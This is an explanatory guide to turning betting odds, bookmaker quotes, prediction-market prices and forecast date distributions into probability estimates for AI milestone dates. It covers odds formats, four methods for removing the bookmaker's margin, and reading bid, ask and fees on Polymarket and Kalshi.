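# Converting betting odds and market prices into probability estimates for AI milestone dates

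## Odds, prices and date forecasts for AI milestones

People have several ways to put a number on when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a milestone, such as doing research as well as human experts. Some bet against a named opponent at agreed odds. Some trade on a prediction market, an exchange for contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Others enter a probability or a date on a forecasting website. Comparing a bet at 3 to 1, a price of 30 cents and a forecast of "October 2030" requires converting them to the same unit.

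An essay in Asterisk (2026) by a former chief technology officer of the forecasting site Metaculus traces the idea of reading forecasts from prices to Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that prices pool scattered local knowledge better than any central planner could. In 2007 Kenneth Arrow, Daniel Kahneman and other scholars published a statement supporting prediction markets as an aid to public and private decisions, and Google, Microsoft and the CIA have experimented with internal ones. Public markets now also reach people who never trade. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026), a study of 1.24 billion trades on the exchange Polymarket, notes that Dow Jones announced in January 2026 that it would show Polymarket odds in *The Wall Street Journal* and *Barron's*. These odds are actually prices, and people often use the two terms loosely.

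### The basic terms

In a hypothetical milestone called the kitchen test, a robot enters a house it has never seen and cooks dinner for four without help. Ann, a hypothetical forecaster, is thinking about this milestone in December 2026.

A probability is a number from 0 to 1, or 0% to 100%, that measures how likely an event is. Ann thinks there is a 40% probability that a robot will pass the kitchen test by the end of 2029. Odds express the same belief as the ratio of the probability that the event happens to the probability that it does not, so Ann's odds are 40 to 60, or 2 to 3. Bettors often reverse the ratio and say "3 to 2 against", and bookmakers use several other formats.

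A contract is a claim that pays one dollar (or one unit of play money) if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. For example, a contract might pay if an American company builds the first robot to pass the test. A deadline contract pays if the event happens by a stated date, such as a robot passing the test by 31 December 2029.

A date distribution gives, for each date, the probability that the event has happened by then. This probability never falls as the date moves later, because a robot that has passed by 2029 has also passed by 2030. Ann's probabilities are 10% for the end of 2027, 52% for the end of 2030 and 80% for the end of 2035. The remaining 20% covers later dates and the possibility that no robot ever passes. The median date is when the probability reaches 50%. Ann's is late October 2030, if her probability grows evenly through that year.

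### Three ways to ask about a date

A question about the kitchen test can ask whether a robot will pass by a given date, whether it will pass in a given year, or when it will pass. Ann's answers to the first two look like this:

| Year | Probability of a pass in that year | Probability of a pass by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 16% | 26% |
| 2029 | 14% | 40% |
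| 2030 | 12% | 52% |
| 2031 | 8% | 60% |
| 2032 to 2035 | 20% | 80% |
| Later or never | 20% | |

Ann can truthfully say that the kitchen test has a 12% chance of being passed during 2030, that it has a 52% chance of being passed by the end of 2030, or that her median date is late October 2030. A reader who saw the two percentages in separate newspaper articles would probably think that two forecasters disagreed sharply. The most likely year in the table is 2028, two years before the median date, because the later probability is spread thinly over many years. Headlines that put the test "most likely in 2028" and "expected in 2030" could therefore both be accurate reports of Ann's forecast.

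Converting between the first two forms takes only addition and subtraction. The probability for the year 2030 is the probability by the end of 2030 minus the probability by the end of 2029, or 52% − 40% = 12%. The third form provides less information when a forecaster publishes only a median date, because a median fixes just one point of the distribution. Somebody with the same median as Ann might put the probability by the end of 2027 at 1% or at 30%.

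Loose wording causes errors here too. "By 2030" can mean by the first or last day of that year, and Ann's probability differs by 12 percentage points between the two readings.

Real prices vary just as widely across deadlines. Fan and colleagues found that on 21 February 2026, a week before the United States struck Iran, Polymarket contracts on a strike cost 20 cents for a deadline of 28 February, 63 cents for 31 March and 75 cents for 31 December. Traders thought a strike unlikely within the week but likely within the year, and someone who looked only at the first price would have concluded that they thought it unlikely altogether. Prices for AI milestones can be misread in the same way, since traders may put a low price on a contract for next December and still be nearly certain that the milestone will be reached within the decade.

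### Where people state beliefs about AI dates

Private bets are the oldest source of odds on AI milestones. Two named people agree on an event, a deadline and what each will pay if they lose, and they usually announce the terms on a blog or social media. The winner collects the loser's money and some credit for having been right in public. A bookmaker instead sets and publishes the odds, and the customer chooses only the stake. A customer who is right gets the stake back, plus winnings in proportion to the odds.

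Kalshi and Polymarket are the two leading real-money prediction markets. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US federal agency, regulates Kalshi. The agency does not supervise Polymarket's main exchange, which runs on a blockchain and takes payment in a digital token pegged to the dollar, but the company has opened a separate regulated exchange, Polymarket US, for American customers. Traders on these exchanges place orders that name a contract, a quantity and usually a price. Readers see the current price, often as a percentage. Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* gives the example of a "yes" contract at 40 cents, which is meant to represent a 40% chance. A buyer who is right receives a dollar, for a gain of 60 cents. Traders can also sell at the current price before the outcome is known, so they can profit from a change of opinion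 about a milestone that is still years away.

Manifold works in much the same way with play money. Traders stake the site's own currency, the displayed percentage moves with their trades, and those who are correct gain currency and standing among other users. Any user can write a question, which the two real-money exchanges do not allow, so questions about distant or loosely defined AI milestones appear easily. One series covers whether artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, will arrive before each of several coming years.

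Metaculus participants submit forecasts instead of trading. They enter a probability for a yes-or-no question or a date distribution for a "when" question, and can revise it at any time. The site combines the individual forecasts into a single one that it shows readers, and for a date question the headline figure is a median date. Accurate forecasters earn points and a place in the rankings, and some tournaments pay prizes, but careless forecasters lose only points. Because nobody buys anything, a Metaculus forecast needs no correction for fees or for money that traders have to tie up.

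### How large the platforms are, and how little of the trading concerns AI

The real-money exchanges grew quickly during 2026. Their combined monthly volume rose from $26 billion in May to $53 billion in July, mostly because of sports, according to *Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July* (Radde, 2026). Kalshi alone traded $114.8 billion in the thirty days to 18 November, according to *Kalshi Volume* (2026) from DeFi Rate, a website that tracks the exchanges and also carries promotions for their apps. That is slightly more than Polymarket's blockchain exchange handled from November 2022 to September 2026, which Fan and colleagues put at about $110 billion from more than 3.1 million accounts. Polymarket US handled a further $14.77 billion or so in October, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Reports a $1.8 Billion Revenue Pace as U.S. Trading Climbs* (2026).

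These totals overstate the money at stake. Pew Research Center explains that the usual measure counts every contract at the full dollar it might pay, regardless of its price, so a three-cent contract on a long shot counts as much as a 97-cent contract on a near-certainty. Kalshi's customers actually paid $25.4 billion in those thirty days.

Very little prediction market trading was on AI. Sports contracts and combos (bets on several events at once) made up about 85% of Kalshi's volume in the thirty days before 20 November, according to *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months* (Chernikova, 2026). DeFi Rate's "Tech" category accounted for $20 million, less than 0.1%. Polymarket's split was similar in the spring, when DeFi Rate's *Prediction Market Volume* listed $24.1 million for technology and $1.8 billion for sports.

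Long-range AI questions can account for only part of those small sums. In data through March 2026, Asterisk counted dozens of AI markets on the two exchanges, with $25 million of trading on which laboratory would have the top model on a given date. Kalshi's "Best AIs this week?" is typical of these markets, and it has no bearing on when AI will reach a milestone in the 2030s.

People will trade a question two years before it is answered if it interests enough of them, so distance in time alone does not explain the neglect. *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026) reports that by early November 2026 traders had traded more than $3 billion in contracts on the 2028 presidential election, more than on all of the 2026 midterms. Where few people trade, a single determined buyer can hold the price away from everyone else's opinion for some time.

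### Why a price looks like a probability

Suppose that Ann finds a contract on the kitchen test, with a deadline at the end of 2029, for sale at 30 cents. She gives the event a probability of 40%. Averaged over the two possible outcomes, the contract is worth this much to her:

0.40 × $1 + 0.60 × $0 = $0.40

By her own estimate, she gains an average of ten cents on each contract she buys. Ben gives the event only a 25% chance, so he would rather bet against it. He can buy a No contract, which pays a dollar if no robot passes in time. It costs about 70 cents and is worth 75 cents to him.

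When Yes costs 30 cents, No has to cost close to 70 because one Yes and one No together always pay exactly a dollar. Fan and colleagues describe how Polymarket keeps the two prices in line. Anyone can exchange a one-dollar token for a pair of contracts, one Yes and one No, or exchange a pair for a token. If a pair sold for 95 cents, a trader could buy it and exchange it for a dollar; if it sold for $1.05, a trader could create pairs for a dollar each and sell them. When Ann orders Yes at 30 cents and Ben orders No at 70 cents, the exchange uses their combined dollar to create a new pair, and they have in effect bet her 30 cents against his 70.

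If a Yes contract that pays $1 trades at 30 cents, a trader who thinks the event has exactly a 30% chance expects no profit from buying or selling. This break-even figure is the contract's implied probability, and it is calculated from the price alone. Traders who think the event is more likely have a reason to buy Yes, which pushes the price up, and those who think it is less likely have a reason to sell, which pushes it down. If every trader believed the chance was 40%, the price could not stay at 30 cents for long. When traders disagree, the price settles somewhere among their beliefs, depending on how much money each of them brings.

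Treating the implied probability as what traders believe requires four assumptions: trading costs nothing, payment comes without delay, everyone can tell whether the event has happened, and traders are indifferent to risk, caring only about the average gain.

Fees make a price a less precise estimate of probability. If the exchange charged one cent per contract, Ann would pay 31 cents for Yes and need to put its probability above 31% to expect a profit, while Ben would pay 71 cents for No and need to put the probability of Yes below 29%. A price of 30 cents would then be compatible with any shared belief between 29% and 31%.

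Delay matters far more for bets on AI milestones than for bets on football matches, which these exchanges pay out the same night. For example, a contract might pay $1 at the end of 2035, on an exchange that pays no interest. In December 2026, a buyer who can earn 4% a year elsewhere should pay no more than about 70 cents for it, even if the event is certain, because 70 cents would grow to about a dollar at that rate over the nine years.

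The outcome of the kitchen test is also easier to dispute than the outcome of a match. A robot might burn the first dinner and succeed with the second, or an engineer might steer it by remote control for ten seconds. The contract pays according to its written rules and the judgment of whoever applies them, so its price reflects the probability of a ruling, which may differ from the probability of the achievement described in its title.

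Hedging, or buying protection against a loss elsewhere, can push a contract's price above the buyer's own probability estimate. A restaurant cook who expects to lose work to robots might pay 35 cents for a $1 contract that she thinks has a 30% chance of paying, because the dollar would arrive just when she needed it. Some real trades are hedges. John Conlon, a director of the broker Greenlight Commodities, told Chernikova that this was true of every trade the firm had arranged on Kalshi so far. One of Kalshi's first large negotiated trades, which Greenlight arranged in April, let an environmental hedge fund take a position on California's auction of carbon allowances. But the firm had only about five active trading parties at the time, and nobody has established how much of Kalshi's volume comes from hedging.

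## Converting odds into probabilities and removing the bookmaker's margin

Ann's 40% probability that a robot will pass the kitchen test by the end of 2029 is equivalent to odds of 3 to 2 against. A British bookmaker would print those odds as 3/2, a French one as 2.5 and an American one as +150. In all three cases, a customer who stakes $10 and wins gets the $10 back plus a $15 profit.

At odds of *a* to *b* against, a customer stakes *b* to make a profit of *a*. If the event has probability *p*, the bet breaks even on average when

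p × a = (1 − p) × b

Solving for *p* gives the implied probability, b/(a + b). For 3 to 2 against, that is 2/(3 + 2), or 40%.

### The formats and their formulas

Fractional odds, the traditional British format, are the odds against an outcome, written as profit/stake. Decimal odds, which most bookmakers in continental Europe and Australia use, give the return on a $1 stake, including the stake. In American odds, a number after a plus sign is the profit on a $100 stake, and a number after a minus sign is the stake needed to make a $100 profit.

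Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds in favour. Bookmakers do not quote them, but statisticians and forecasters use them for calculation.

| Format | Quote | Probability from the quote | Quote from the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds against | a to b | b/(a + b) | (1 − p) to p |
| Odds in favour | a to b | a/(a + b) | p to (1 − p) |
| Fractional | a/b | b/(a + b) | (1 − p)/p |
| Decimal | d | 1/d | 1/p |
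| American, p below 50% | +A | 100/(A + 100) | +100 × (1 − p)/p |
| American, p above 50% | −A | A/(A + 100) | −100 × p/(1 − p) |
| Log-odds | L | 1/(1 + e^−L) | ln(p/(1 − p)) |

In the last row, ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. Some writers use base 2 or base 10 instead, so two sets of log-odds are directly comparable only if they use the same base.

Here are six probabilities in every format:

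| Probability | Odds in favour | Odds against | Fractional | Decimal | American | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 99 to 1 | 99/1 | 100 | +9900 | −4.60 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 9 to 1 | 9/1 | 10 | +900 | −2.20 |
| 25% | 1 to 3 | 3 to 1 | 3/1 | 4 | +300 | −1.10 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1/1 ("evens") | 2 | +100 | 0 |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 1 to 4 | 1/4 | 1.25 | −400 | 1.39 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 1 to 19 | 1/19 | 1.05 | −1900 | 2.94 |

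Log-odds are useful for judging how much a forecaster's view has changed. Moving from 1% to 10% and moving from 50% to 59% both add nine percentage points, but the first is a change of 2.40 in log-odds and the second a change of only 0.36. This fits the intuition that the first move requires much stronger evidence.

### How people misread odds

Odds written with "to" are easy to confuse with probabilities written with "in". Odds of "10 to 1" against mean one chance in eleven, or 9.1%, while "1 in 10" means 10%. Few decisions about AI depend on that difference, but it grows as the odds shorten. For example, "2 to 1" against means 33.3%, while "1 in 2" means 50%.

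Confusing odds in favour with odds against does more damage. Bookmakers quote odds against, while people who write about probability theory usually quote odds in favour. In Arbital's *Normalization (probability)*, an entry in an online reference work, a presidential candidate with odds of 3 : 2 has a 60% chance of winning, whereas a bookmaker's 3/2 means 40%. The two readings always add up to 100%, so the error is small near even odds and grows as the odds move away from even. Odds of 9 to 1 could mean either 10% or 90%. British bettors add the word "on" to show odds in favour, so "4 to 1" means a 20% chance and "4 to 1 on" means 80%. Leaving the minus sign off American odds of −400 produces the same error.

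Decimal odds give the total return on each dollar staked, including the stake, but they can be misread as profit. Decimal odds of 4 pay a profit of $3 per dollar, so they correspond to 3 to 1 against and a probability of 25%. Reading them as "4 to 1" gives 20%. The error is small at long odds but large for likely events. Reading decimal odds of 21 as "21 to 1" changes the probability from 4.8% to 4.5%, while treating decimal odds of 1.5 as profit changes it from 66.7% to 40%. Some Asian bookmakers do quote profit as a decimal, a format called Hong Kong odds, so the correct calculation depends on which format the bookmaker uses.

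Some sources also call a percentage "odds", but a number with a percentage sign is almost always a probability. Polymarket's *Anthropic IPO by __?*, a page where traders bet on when the AI company Anthropic will sell shares to the public, has "Predictions & Odds 2026" in its title. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* has the same kind of title above a list of percentages and prices in cents, including 66% for a valuation between $1.50 trillion and $1.75 trillion. If that 66% were read as odds of 0.66 to 1 in favour, the probability would be 39.8%. Both uses of "odds" can appear within a few lines of each other. EconoTimes' *Kalshi Traders Put Anthropic's 2026 IPO Announcement Odds at 75%* (2026) gives a probability in its headline, then calls Anthropic the only company "above even odds" in its first sentence, using the betting term for 50%.

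### Rare events and likely ones

Confusing odds with probability causes little error for rare events because the two numbers are almost equal. The odds in favour, written as a single number, are p/(1 − p). When p is small, the divisor is close to 1, so a probability of 1% gives odds of 0.0101. As p grows, the divisor shrinks and the odds exceed the probability by more. A probability of 10% gives odds of 0.11, 50% gives 1, 80% gives 4 and 95% gives 19. The difference is p²/(1 − p), so for small probabilities it grows roughly with the square of the probability.

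In a forecast about dates, confusing odds with probabilities can therefore be harmless for an early deadline but serious for a late one. Ann's probabilities of 10% for the end of 2027 and 80% for the end of 2035 correspond to odds of 0.11 and 4. The 4 is clearly not a probability, but people do confuse changes in odds with changes in probability.

Suppose that a robotics company publishes an impressive video and a columnist writes that the odds of an early pass have doubled. If the columnist means odds, the effect on the probability depends on the starting point:

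| Probability before | Odds before | Odds after doubling | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 2 to 99 | 2.0% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 2 to 9 | 18.2% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 66.7% |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 38 to 1 | 97.4% |

Doubling the odds roughly doubles a small probability but adds little to a large one. A probability above 50% cannot double, whereas odds have no upper limit. Similarly, if Ann cut her probability for 2035 from 80% to 40%, she would halve the probability but divide the odds by six, from 4 to 0.67.

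### The bookmaker's margin

To make a profit, bookmakers pay winners somewhat less than fair odds would require. Lower payouts mean higher implied probabilities, so the implied probabilities of all the possible outcomes add up to more than 100%. The excess over 100% is the bookmaker's margin.

In an invented example, a bookmaker takes bets in December 2026 on when a milestone will arrive. The decimal odds are 21 for 2027, 6 for 2028, 4 for 2029 and 1.5 for "later", which includes never. The implied probabilities are

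1/21 + 1/6 + 1/4 + 1/1.5 = 4.8% + 16.7% + 25.0% + 66.7% = 113.1%

and the margin is 13.1%. A customer who wanted to collect exactly $100 whatever happened would have to stake $4.76 on 2027, $16.67 on 2028, $25 on 2029 and $66.67 on "later", for a total of $113.10. The bookmaker would keep $13.10, which is 11.6% of the money staked.

Bettors may call either percentage the margin. Whelan (2024), in *On Estimates of Insider Trading in Sports Betting*, cites the accounts of Flutter, which owns the bookmaker Paddy Power. Flutter kept 10.7% of the money that customers in Britain and Ireland staked on sports in 2022 and 11.8% in 2023. Both figures are shares of stakes, so they are comparable with the 11.6%. The word "overround" is also ambiguous. Whelan uses it for the total, 1.131 in the example, while others use it for the excess over 1, which is 0.131.

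*Expected Values and Variances in Bookmaker Payouts* shows that a total below 100% would guarantee customers a profit. If the bookmaker in the example offered 2 instead of 1.5 on "later", the implied probabilities would add up to 96.4%. A customer could then stake $96.43 across the four outcomes and be sure of getting $100 back. Customers sometimes find such totals by taking the best odds on each outcome from different bookmakers. Exchanges such as Polymarket have no bookmaker, but the gap between their buying and selling prices can also push the total above 100%.

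The total can be used to find the margin only if exactly one of the outcomes must happen. Bets on successive deadlines don't meet this condition because they overlap. Ann's probabilities that the milestone arrives by the end of 2027, 2028, 2029 and 2030 are 10%, 26%, 40% and 52%. They add up to 128% although Ann charges no margin, and adjusting them to total 100% would distort a coherent forecast. To remove the margin from a bet on a single deadline, a reader needs both the odds that the milestone arrives in time and the odds that it does not.

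### Four ways to remove the margin

Recovering probabilities that add up to 100% requires deciding how much of the margin to attribute to each outcome. The odds alone don't determine this, so every method relies on an assumption about how bookmakers behave. The methods' names vary between guides, so their formulas identify them more reliably. Below, *r* is an outcome's implied probability (1 divided by its decimal odds), *S* is the sum of the implied probabilities and *n* is the number of outcomes.

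| Method | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | Later or never | Average return on $1 bet on 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (margin included) | 4.8% | 16.7% | 25.0% | 66.7% | $1.00 |
| Proportional | 4.2% | 14.7% | 22.1% | 58.9% | $0.88 |
| Power | 3.1% | 13.1% | 20.7% | 63.1% | $0.66 |
| Shin | 2.7% | 13.8% | 21.7% | 61.8% | $0.57 |
| Additive | 1.5% | 13.4% | 21.7% | 63.4% | $0.31 |

The last column shows each probability for 2027 multiplied by the decimal odds of 21. This is what a customer would get back on average per unit staked if the method were right.

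The **proportional method** divides each implied probability by the total, so that p = r/S. For 2027 this gives 4.76%/1.131, or 4.2%. *Convert Between Bookmaker Odds and Probabilities* (Lindstrøm, 2023), the manual for a package in the programming language R, calls this the "basic" method; other guides call it "multiplicative" or "normalisation". The result is correct if the bookmaker takes the same share of every dollar, whichever outcome the customer backs. In the example, a customer would then lose an average of 11.6 cents per dollar on any of the four bets. This assumption usually fails in sports betting records, where customers tend to lose more per dollar on outsiders than on favourites, a pattern known as the favourite-longshot bias.

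The **additive method** subtracts an equal part of the margin from each outcome, so that p = r − (S − 1)/n. Here each outcome loses 13.1/4, or about 3.3 percentage points. This would be right if the bookmaker had added the same number of points to every outcome. But 3.3 points are a small part of the 66.7% for "later" and more than two thirds of the 4.8% for 2027, and a bookmaker who priced this way would pay back on average only 31 cents per dollar bet on 2027. The method can also produce negative probabilities, and would put 2027 slightly below zero if its odds were 41 instead of 21. Lindstrøm's package also offers an option called "Weights Proportional to the Odds", which reduces to the same formula.

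**Power.** This method raises each implied probability to the same power, giving p = r^k, with *k* chosen so that the results add up to 100%. No simple formula gives *k*, but it can be found by trial and error. Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a power slightly above 1 shrinks it, and shrinks small numbers proportionally more. In the example, *k* is about 1.136, and 2027 loses about a third of its implied probability while "later" loses only a twentieth. The method therefore builds in a favourite-longshot bias whose size depends on the margin. Lindstrøm explains that one well-known betting guide calls this the "logarithmic" method, but penaltyblog's *Implied Odds Probabilities*, a guide to a package for football statistics, lists "power" and "logarithmic" as separate choices. Lindstrøm's software reports the inverse of the exponent, so for this example it would show 0.88 instead of 1.136.

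**Shin's method.** The economist Hyun Song Shin derived the favourite-longshot bias from the bookmaker's fear of better-informed customers. Shin (1992), in *Prices of State Contingent Claims with Insider Traders, and the Favourite-Longshot Bias*, modelled bets on a horse race in which some bettors have inside information. Whelan sets out the model in steps. A fraction *z* of the money comes from insiders who know which outcome will occur. The other customers spread their money across the outcomes in line with the true probabilities, so an outcome with probability *p* attracts a share *p* of their bets. If that outcome occurs, the winning bets make up this share of all the money staked:

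z + (1 − z) × p

The bookmaker cannot tell the two groups apart and sets odds to maximise profit, subject to a limit on the total *S*. Shin added the assumption that competition drives the average profit to zero. The odds then satisfy

r²/S = z × p + (1 − z) × p²

for every outcome, and solving this equation for *p* gives

p = [√(z² + 4(1 − z) × r²/S) − z] / [2(1 − z)]

Only *z* is still unknown. With *z* at zero, the four probabilities in the example add up to 106.3%. Raising *z* lowers the total, which reaches 100% when *z* is about 4.7%.

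Insiders hurt the bookmaker most when a long shot wins, because few ordinary customers have backed it. In the example, insiders would hold nearly two thirds of the winning money if the milestone arrived in 2027, but about 7% if it arrived after 2029 or never. A bookmaker who fears this will cut the odds on the long shot more than on other outcomes, and Shin's formula reverses that cut.

Whelan shows that the estimate of *z*, 4.7% in the example, mostly reflects the size of the margin, so it should not be read as the share of money that comes from people with inside knowledge. Suppose a bookmaker with no insiders among the customers offers equal odds on two equally strong teams, with implied probabilities that add up to 105%. The formula still gives a *z* of 5%, because it assumes that the bookmaker makes no profit and that the whole margin covers losses to insiders. Applied to professional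 tennis and European football, it suggests that insiders place between 3% and 6% of the money, which Whelan finds hard to believe for such closely watched events. Insider betting is an even less plausible explanation of the margin for AI dates. An employee of a laboratory may know about an announcement due next month, but nobody in 2026 knows that a milestone will arrive in 2029. The probabilities may still be useful, since they correct long shots in the direction that betting records support. With only two outcomes, Shin's method gives the same answer as the additive one.

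### Why the choice matters most for early dates

For "later", the four methods give probabilities between 58.9% and 63.4%, and most readers would draw the same conclusion from either figure. For 2027, they give between 1.5% and 4.2%, or from 1 chance in 67 to 1 in 24. The highest estimate is only 2.7 percentage points above the lowest, but it is almost three times as large. That ratio matters to someone deciding whether to prepare for an early arrival, because the expected benefit of preparing changes by the same factor.

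The probability estimated for an unlikely outcome is sensitive to the method used to remove the bookmaker's margin, because the margin can be as large as the probability itself. The choice of method matters little when the margin is small and no outcome is a long shot. For example, penaltyblog's guide uses a football match with American odds of +170, +130 and +340 and a margin of 3.2%. The proportional method gives probabilities of 35.9%, 42.1% and 22.0%, and Shin's method gives 35.9%, 42.3% and 21.7%.

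Tests on sports results slightly favour some correction for long shots. *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* (Goto, Takeishi and Yairi, 2026) converted the odds of five bookmakers on 90,014 football matches and scored each method by the probability it gave to the actual result. The proportional method came last for all five bookmakers, behind the power method and two versions of Shin's. The paper did not test the additive method. At the bookmaker with the widest gap, the best method typically gave the actual result a probability of about 40.05% where the proportional method gave 40%. Football matches rarely have outcomes as unlikely as the one for 2027, so these scores provide little evidence about the range where the methods disagree most.

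Goto and colleagues also proposed their own method, which scored best for three of the five bookmakers. It lowers every implied probability by the same number of standard errors, a measure of statistical uncertainty. It assumes that the number of bets on an outcome is proportional to the outcome's implied probability. Applied to the milestone odds, their formula gives 2027 a probability of 0.9%, lower than any of the four older methods does.

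Other results are mixed. Štrumbelj's *A Comment on the Bias of Probabilities Derived From Betting Odds* (2016) found that the proportional method gives biased probabilities, and that switching to Shin's method can reverse a study's conclusions about how uncertain matches were. But Matter of Stats' *Removing Vig from Bookmaker Prices* found the proportional method hard to beat on Australian football. Even in Goto and colleagues' data, the proportional method predicted about the right number of draws, while the methods that correct for long shots tended to predict too few. Draws are usually long shots, but bookmakers apparently do not price them like weak teams. No comparable record exists for AI milestones, so nobody can check whether bookmakers treat an early date more like a draw or a weak team.

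A bookmaker can also divide milestone dates into periods in many ways, unlike football results, and the choice can change the estimate for a period even if its own odds stay the same. Suppose the bookmaker merged 2028 and 2029 into one outcome at odds of 2.4 and left the other odds unchanged. The merged outcome's implied probability would be 41.7%, exactly the sum of the two it replaced, so the margin would still be 13.1%. The proportional method would still give 4.2% for 2027, but the power method's estimate would fall from 3.1% to 2.7%, and the additive method's from 1.5% to 0.4%.

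A single figure with a decimal point is too precise for an unlikely date. A fair reading of the odds of 21 on 2027 would be "about 3%, plausibly from 1% to 4%". For 2028 and 2029, a reader can use the power method or Shin's method and round to the nearest whole percentage.

The order of the methods' estimates can also change with the odds. Suppose another bookmaker offers decimal odds of 8 that the milestone will arrive by the end of 2027 and 1.08 that it will not, for a margin of 5.1%. The proportional method gives 11.9%, the additive method and Shin's both give 10.0%, and the power method now gives the lowest estimate, 8.7%.

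News reports often give the odds for only one side, such as "20/1 on a 2027 arrival". Without the other odds, readers cannot sum the implied probabilities to calculate the margin. The implied probability of 4.8% is then best read as an upper limit on the bookmaker's own estimate, which could easily be half as large.

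## Reading a contract's price as a probability

On an exchange, prices come from traders' orders instead of a bookmaker's odds. Buyers pay one price for a contract, sellers receive a lower one, and the exchange often displays a third. "The price" in a news report may be any of these.

### Bid, ask, midpoint and last trade

Suppose Ann wants to buy contracts on the kitchen test with the 2029 deadline. She can place a limit order, which sets the highest price she will pay, or a market order, which accepts the best price on offer. Unmatched limit orders stay in a list called the order book. The bid is the highest price a buyer in the book is offering, and the ask is the lowest price a seller in the book will accept. The spread is the difference between the bid and the ask, and the midpoint is their average. The last trade is the price at which a contract most recently sold.

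Polymarket's guide for traders, *Prices & Orderbook*, gives the example of a contract with a bid of 34 cents and an ask of 40 cents. The site displays the midpoint, 37%. Traders can't count on getting a price of 37 cents, because anyone buying immediately pays 40 cents and anyone selling immediately gets 34.

If the spread is wider than 10 cents, Polymarket displays the last trade price instead of the midpoint between the bid and the ask, so the percentage on the screen can jump without a new trade. Suppose the bid is 20 cents, the ask is 30 cents and the last trade was at 30 cents. The site shows 25%. If the best buyer then lowers the bid to 19 cents, the spread grows to 11 cents and the display rises to 30%, even though the only change was a lower bid.

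The bid and the ask also apply only to the number of contracts that traders have offered to buy or sell at those prices. If one seller offers 50 contracts at 40 cents and the next offers 50 at 45 cents, a buyer of 100 contracts pays 42.5 cents on average. On a question that few people trade, an order worth a few hundred dollars can use up every offer near the midpoint.

Polymarket's pages usually show buttons to buy Yes and No but don't show a bid. Because a Yes and No pair is always worth a dollar, an order to buy Yes at 60 cents is equivalent to an offer to sell No at 40 cents. The bid for Yes is therefore 100 cents minus the price to buy No.

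### The quotes on Anthropic's share sale

On 4 November 2026, Polymarket listed eight outcomes for Anthropic's valuation at its initial public offering (IPO). A set of contracts on the year an AI milestone arrives would work the same way. All figures below are in cents, and the last two columns are calculated from the prices on the buttons.

| Valuation | Buy Yes (ask) | Buy No | Bid for Yes | Midpoint |
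|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1.25 trillion | 2.4 | 99.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| $1.25 to $1.50 trillion | 7.8 | 94.9 | 5.1 | 6.45 |
| $1.50 to $1.75 trillion | 68.3 | 37.3 | 62.7 | 65.5 |
| $1.75 to $2.00 trillion | 21.0 | 85.0 | 15.0 | 18.0 |
| $2.00 to $2.25 trillion | 11.1 | 96.8 | 3.2 | 7.15 |
| $2.25 to $2.50 trillion | 0.6 | 99.7 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| $2.50 trillion or more | 0.3 | 99.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
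| No IPO by 31 December 2027 | 2.5 | 99.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Total | 114.0 | | 87.8 | 100.9 |

Buying both Yes and No on the leading range costs 68.3 + 37.3 = 105.6 cents. The 5.6 cents above the 100-cent payout is the spread, which a trader pays for buying immediately instead of waiting for a better price.

The midpoint is the best of these numbers to read as a probability. One of the eight outcomes has to happen, so their probabilities must add up to 100%. The asks add up to 114%, because each is the price an impatient buyer pays, and the bids add up to 87.8%. The midpoints add up to 100.9%. Dividing each midpoint by 1.009 would make the total exactly 100%, but it would lower the leading range only from 65.5% to 64.9%, which is much less than the gap between its bid and its ask.

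The total is a useful check only if it includes every outcome. For the seven valuation ranges alone, the asks add up to 111.5 cents, the bids to 87.1 and the midpoints to 99.3. The midpoints should add up to less than 100 here, because the ranges leave out the chance that Anthropic does not sell shares in time, so 99.3 is not a better result than 100.9.

The same page gave three percentages for the leading range. The chart showed 65.5%, the midpoint between the bid and the ask. The FAQ gave 68%, which is the ask without its decimal, and described it as the chance that "the market collectively assigns". A short news summary gave 62.8%, close to the bid. Three journalists could each copy a different number from this page, publish 63%, 66% and 68% on the same day, and make readers think that opinion was moving.

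A difference of a few percentage points matters more for an unlikely outcome than for a likely one. The range from $2.00 to $2.25 trillion had a bid of 3.2 cents and an ask of 11.1, so its displayed probability of 7% could have meant anything from 3% to 11%. Unlikely outcomes often have wide spreads relative to their price. Dubach's *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* reports a median spread of about 400 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) for Polymarket contracts between 40 and 60 cents, and of 1,300 to 1,800 for contracts below 10 cents. Contracts on an early arrival of an AI milestone usually cost less than 10 cents, so a reader who sees "4%" for one of them should check the bid and the ask before repeating it.

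### What fees add

Both large exchanges charge a fee that is highest for contracts near 50 cents. In Kalshi's filing with its regulator, the fee for *C* contracts at a price of *P* dollars is

0.07 × C × P × (1 − P)

rounded up to the next cent. Polymarket uses the same formula with a rate that depends on the subject. River Markets, which publishes guides to both exchanges, gives Polymarket's rate for technology as 4% since 30 March 2026. Before rounding, the fees per contract are as follows:

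| Price | Kalshi fee | Polymarket fee, technology |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 0.33 cents | 0.19 cents |
| 20 cents | 1.12 cents | 0.64 cents |
| 50 cents | 1.75 cents | 1.00 cent |
| 80 cents | 1.12 cents | 0.64 cents |

Kalshi's fee on a five-cent contract is less than a cent before rounding, but that is 6.7% of the stake, compared with 3.5% for a 50-cent contract. Rounding can increase that share. Under the formula in the filing, a buyer of a single five-cent contract would pay a one-cent fee, or 20% of the price.

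These rates apply to takers, who accept an order that is already waiting. Makers, who place the waiting orders, pay nothing on Polymarket and about a quarter of the taker rate on Kalshi. Makers can also earn the spread, but their orders may never be filled.

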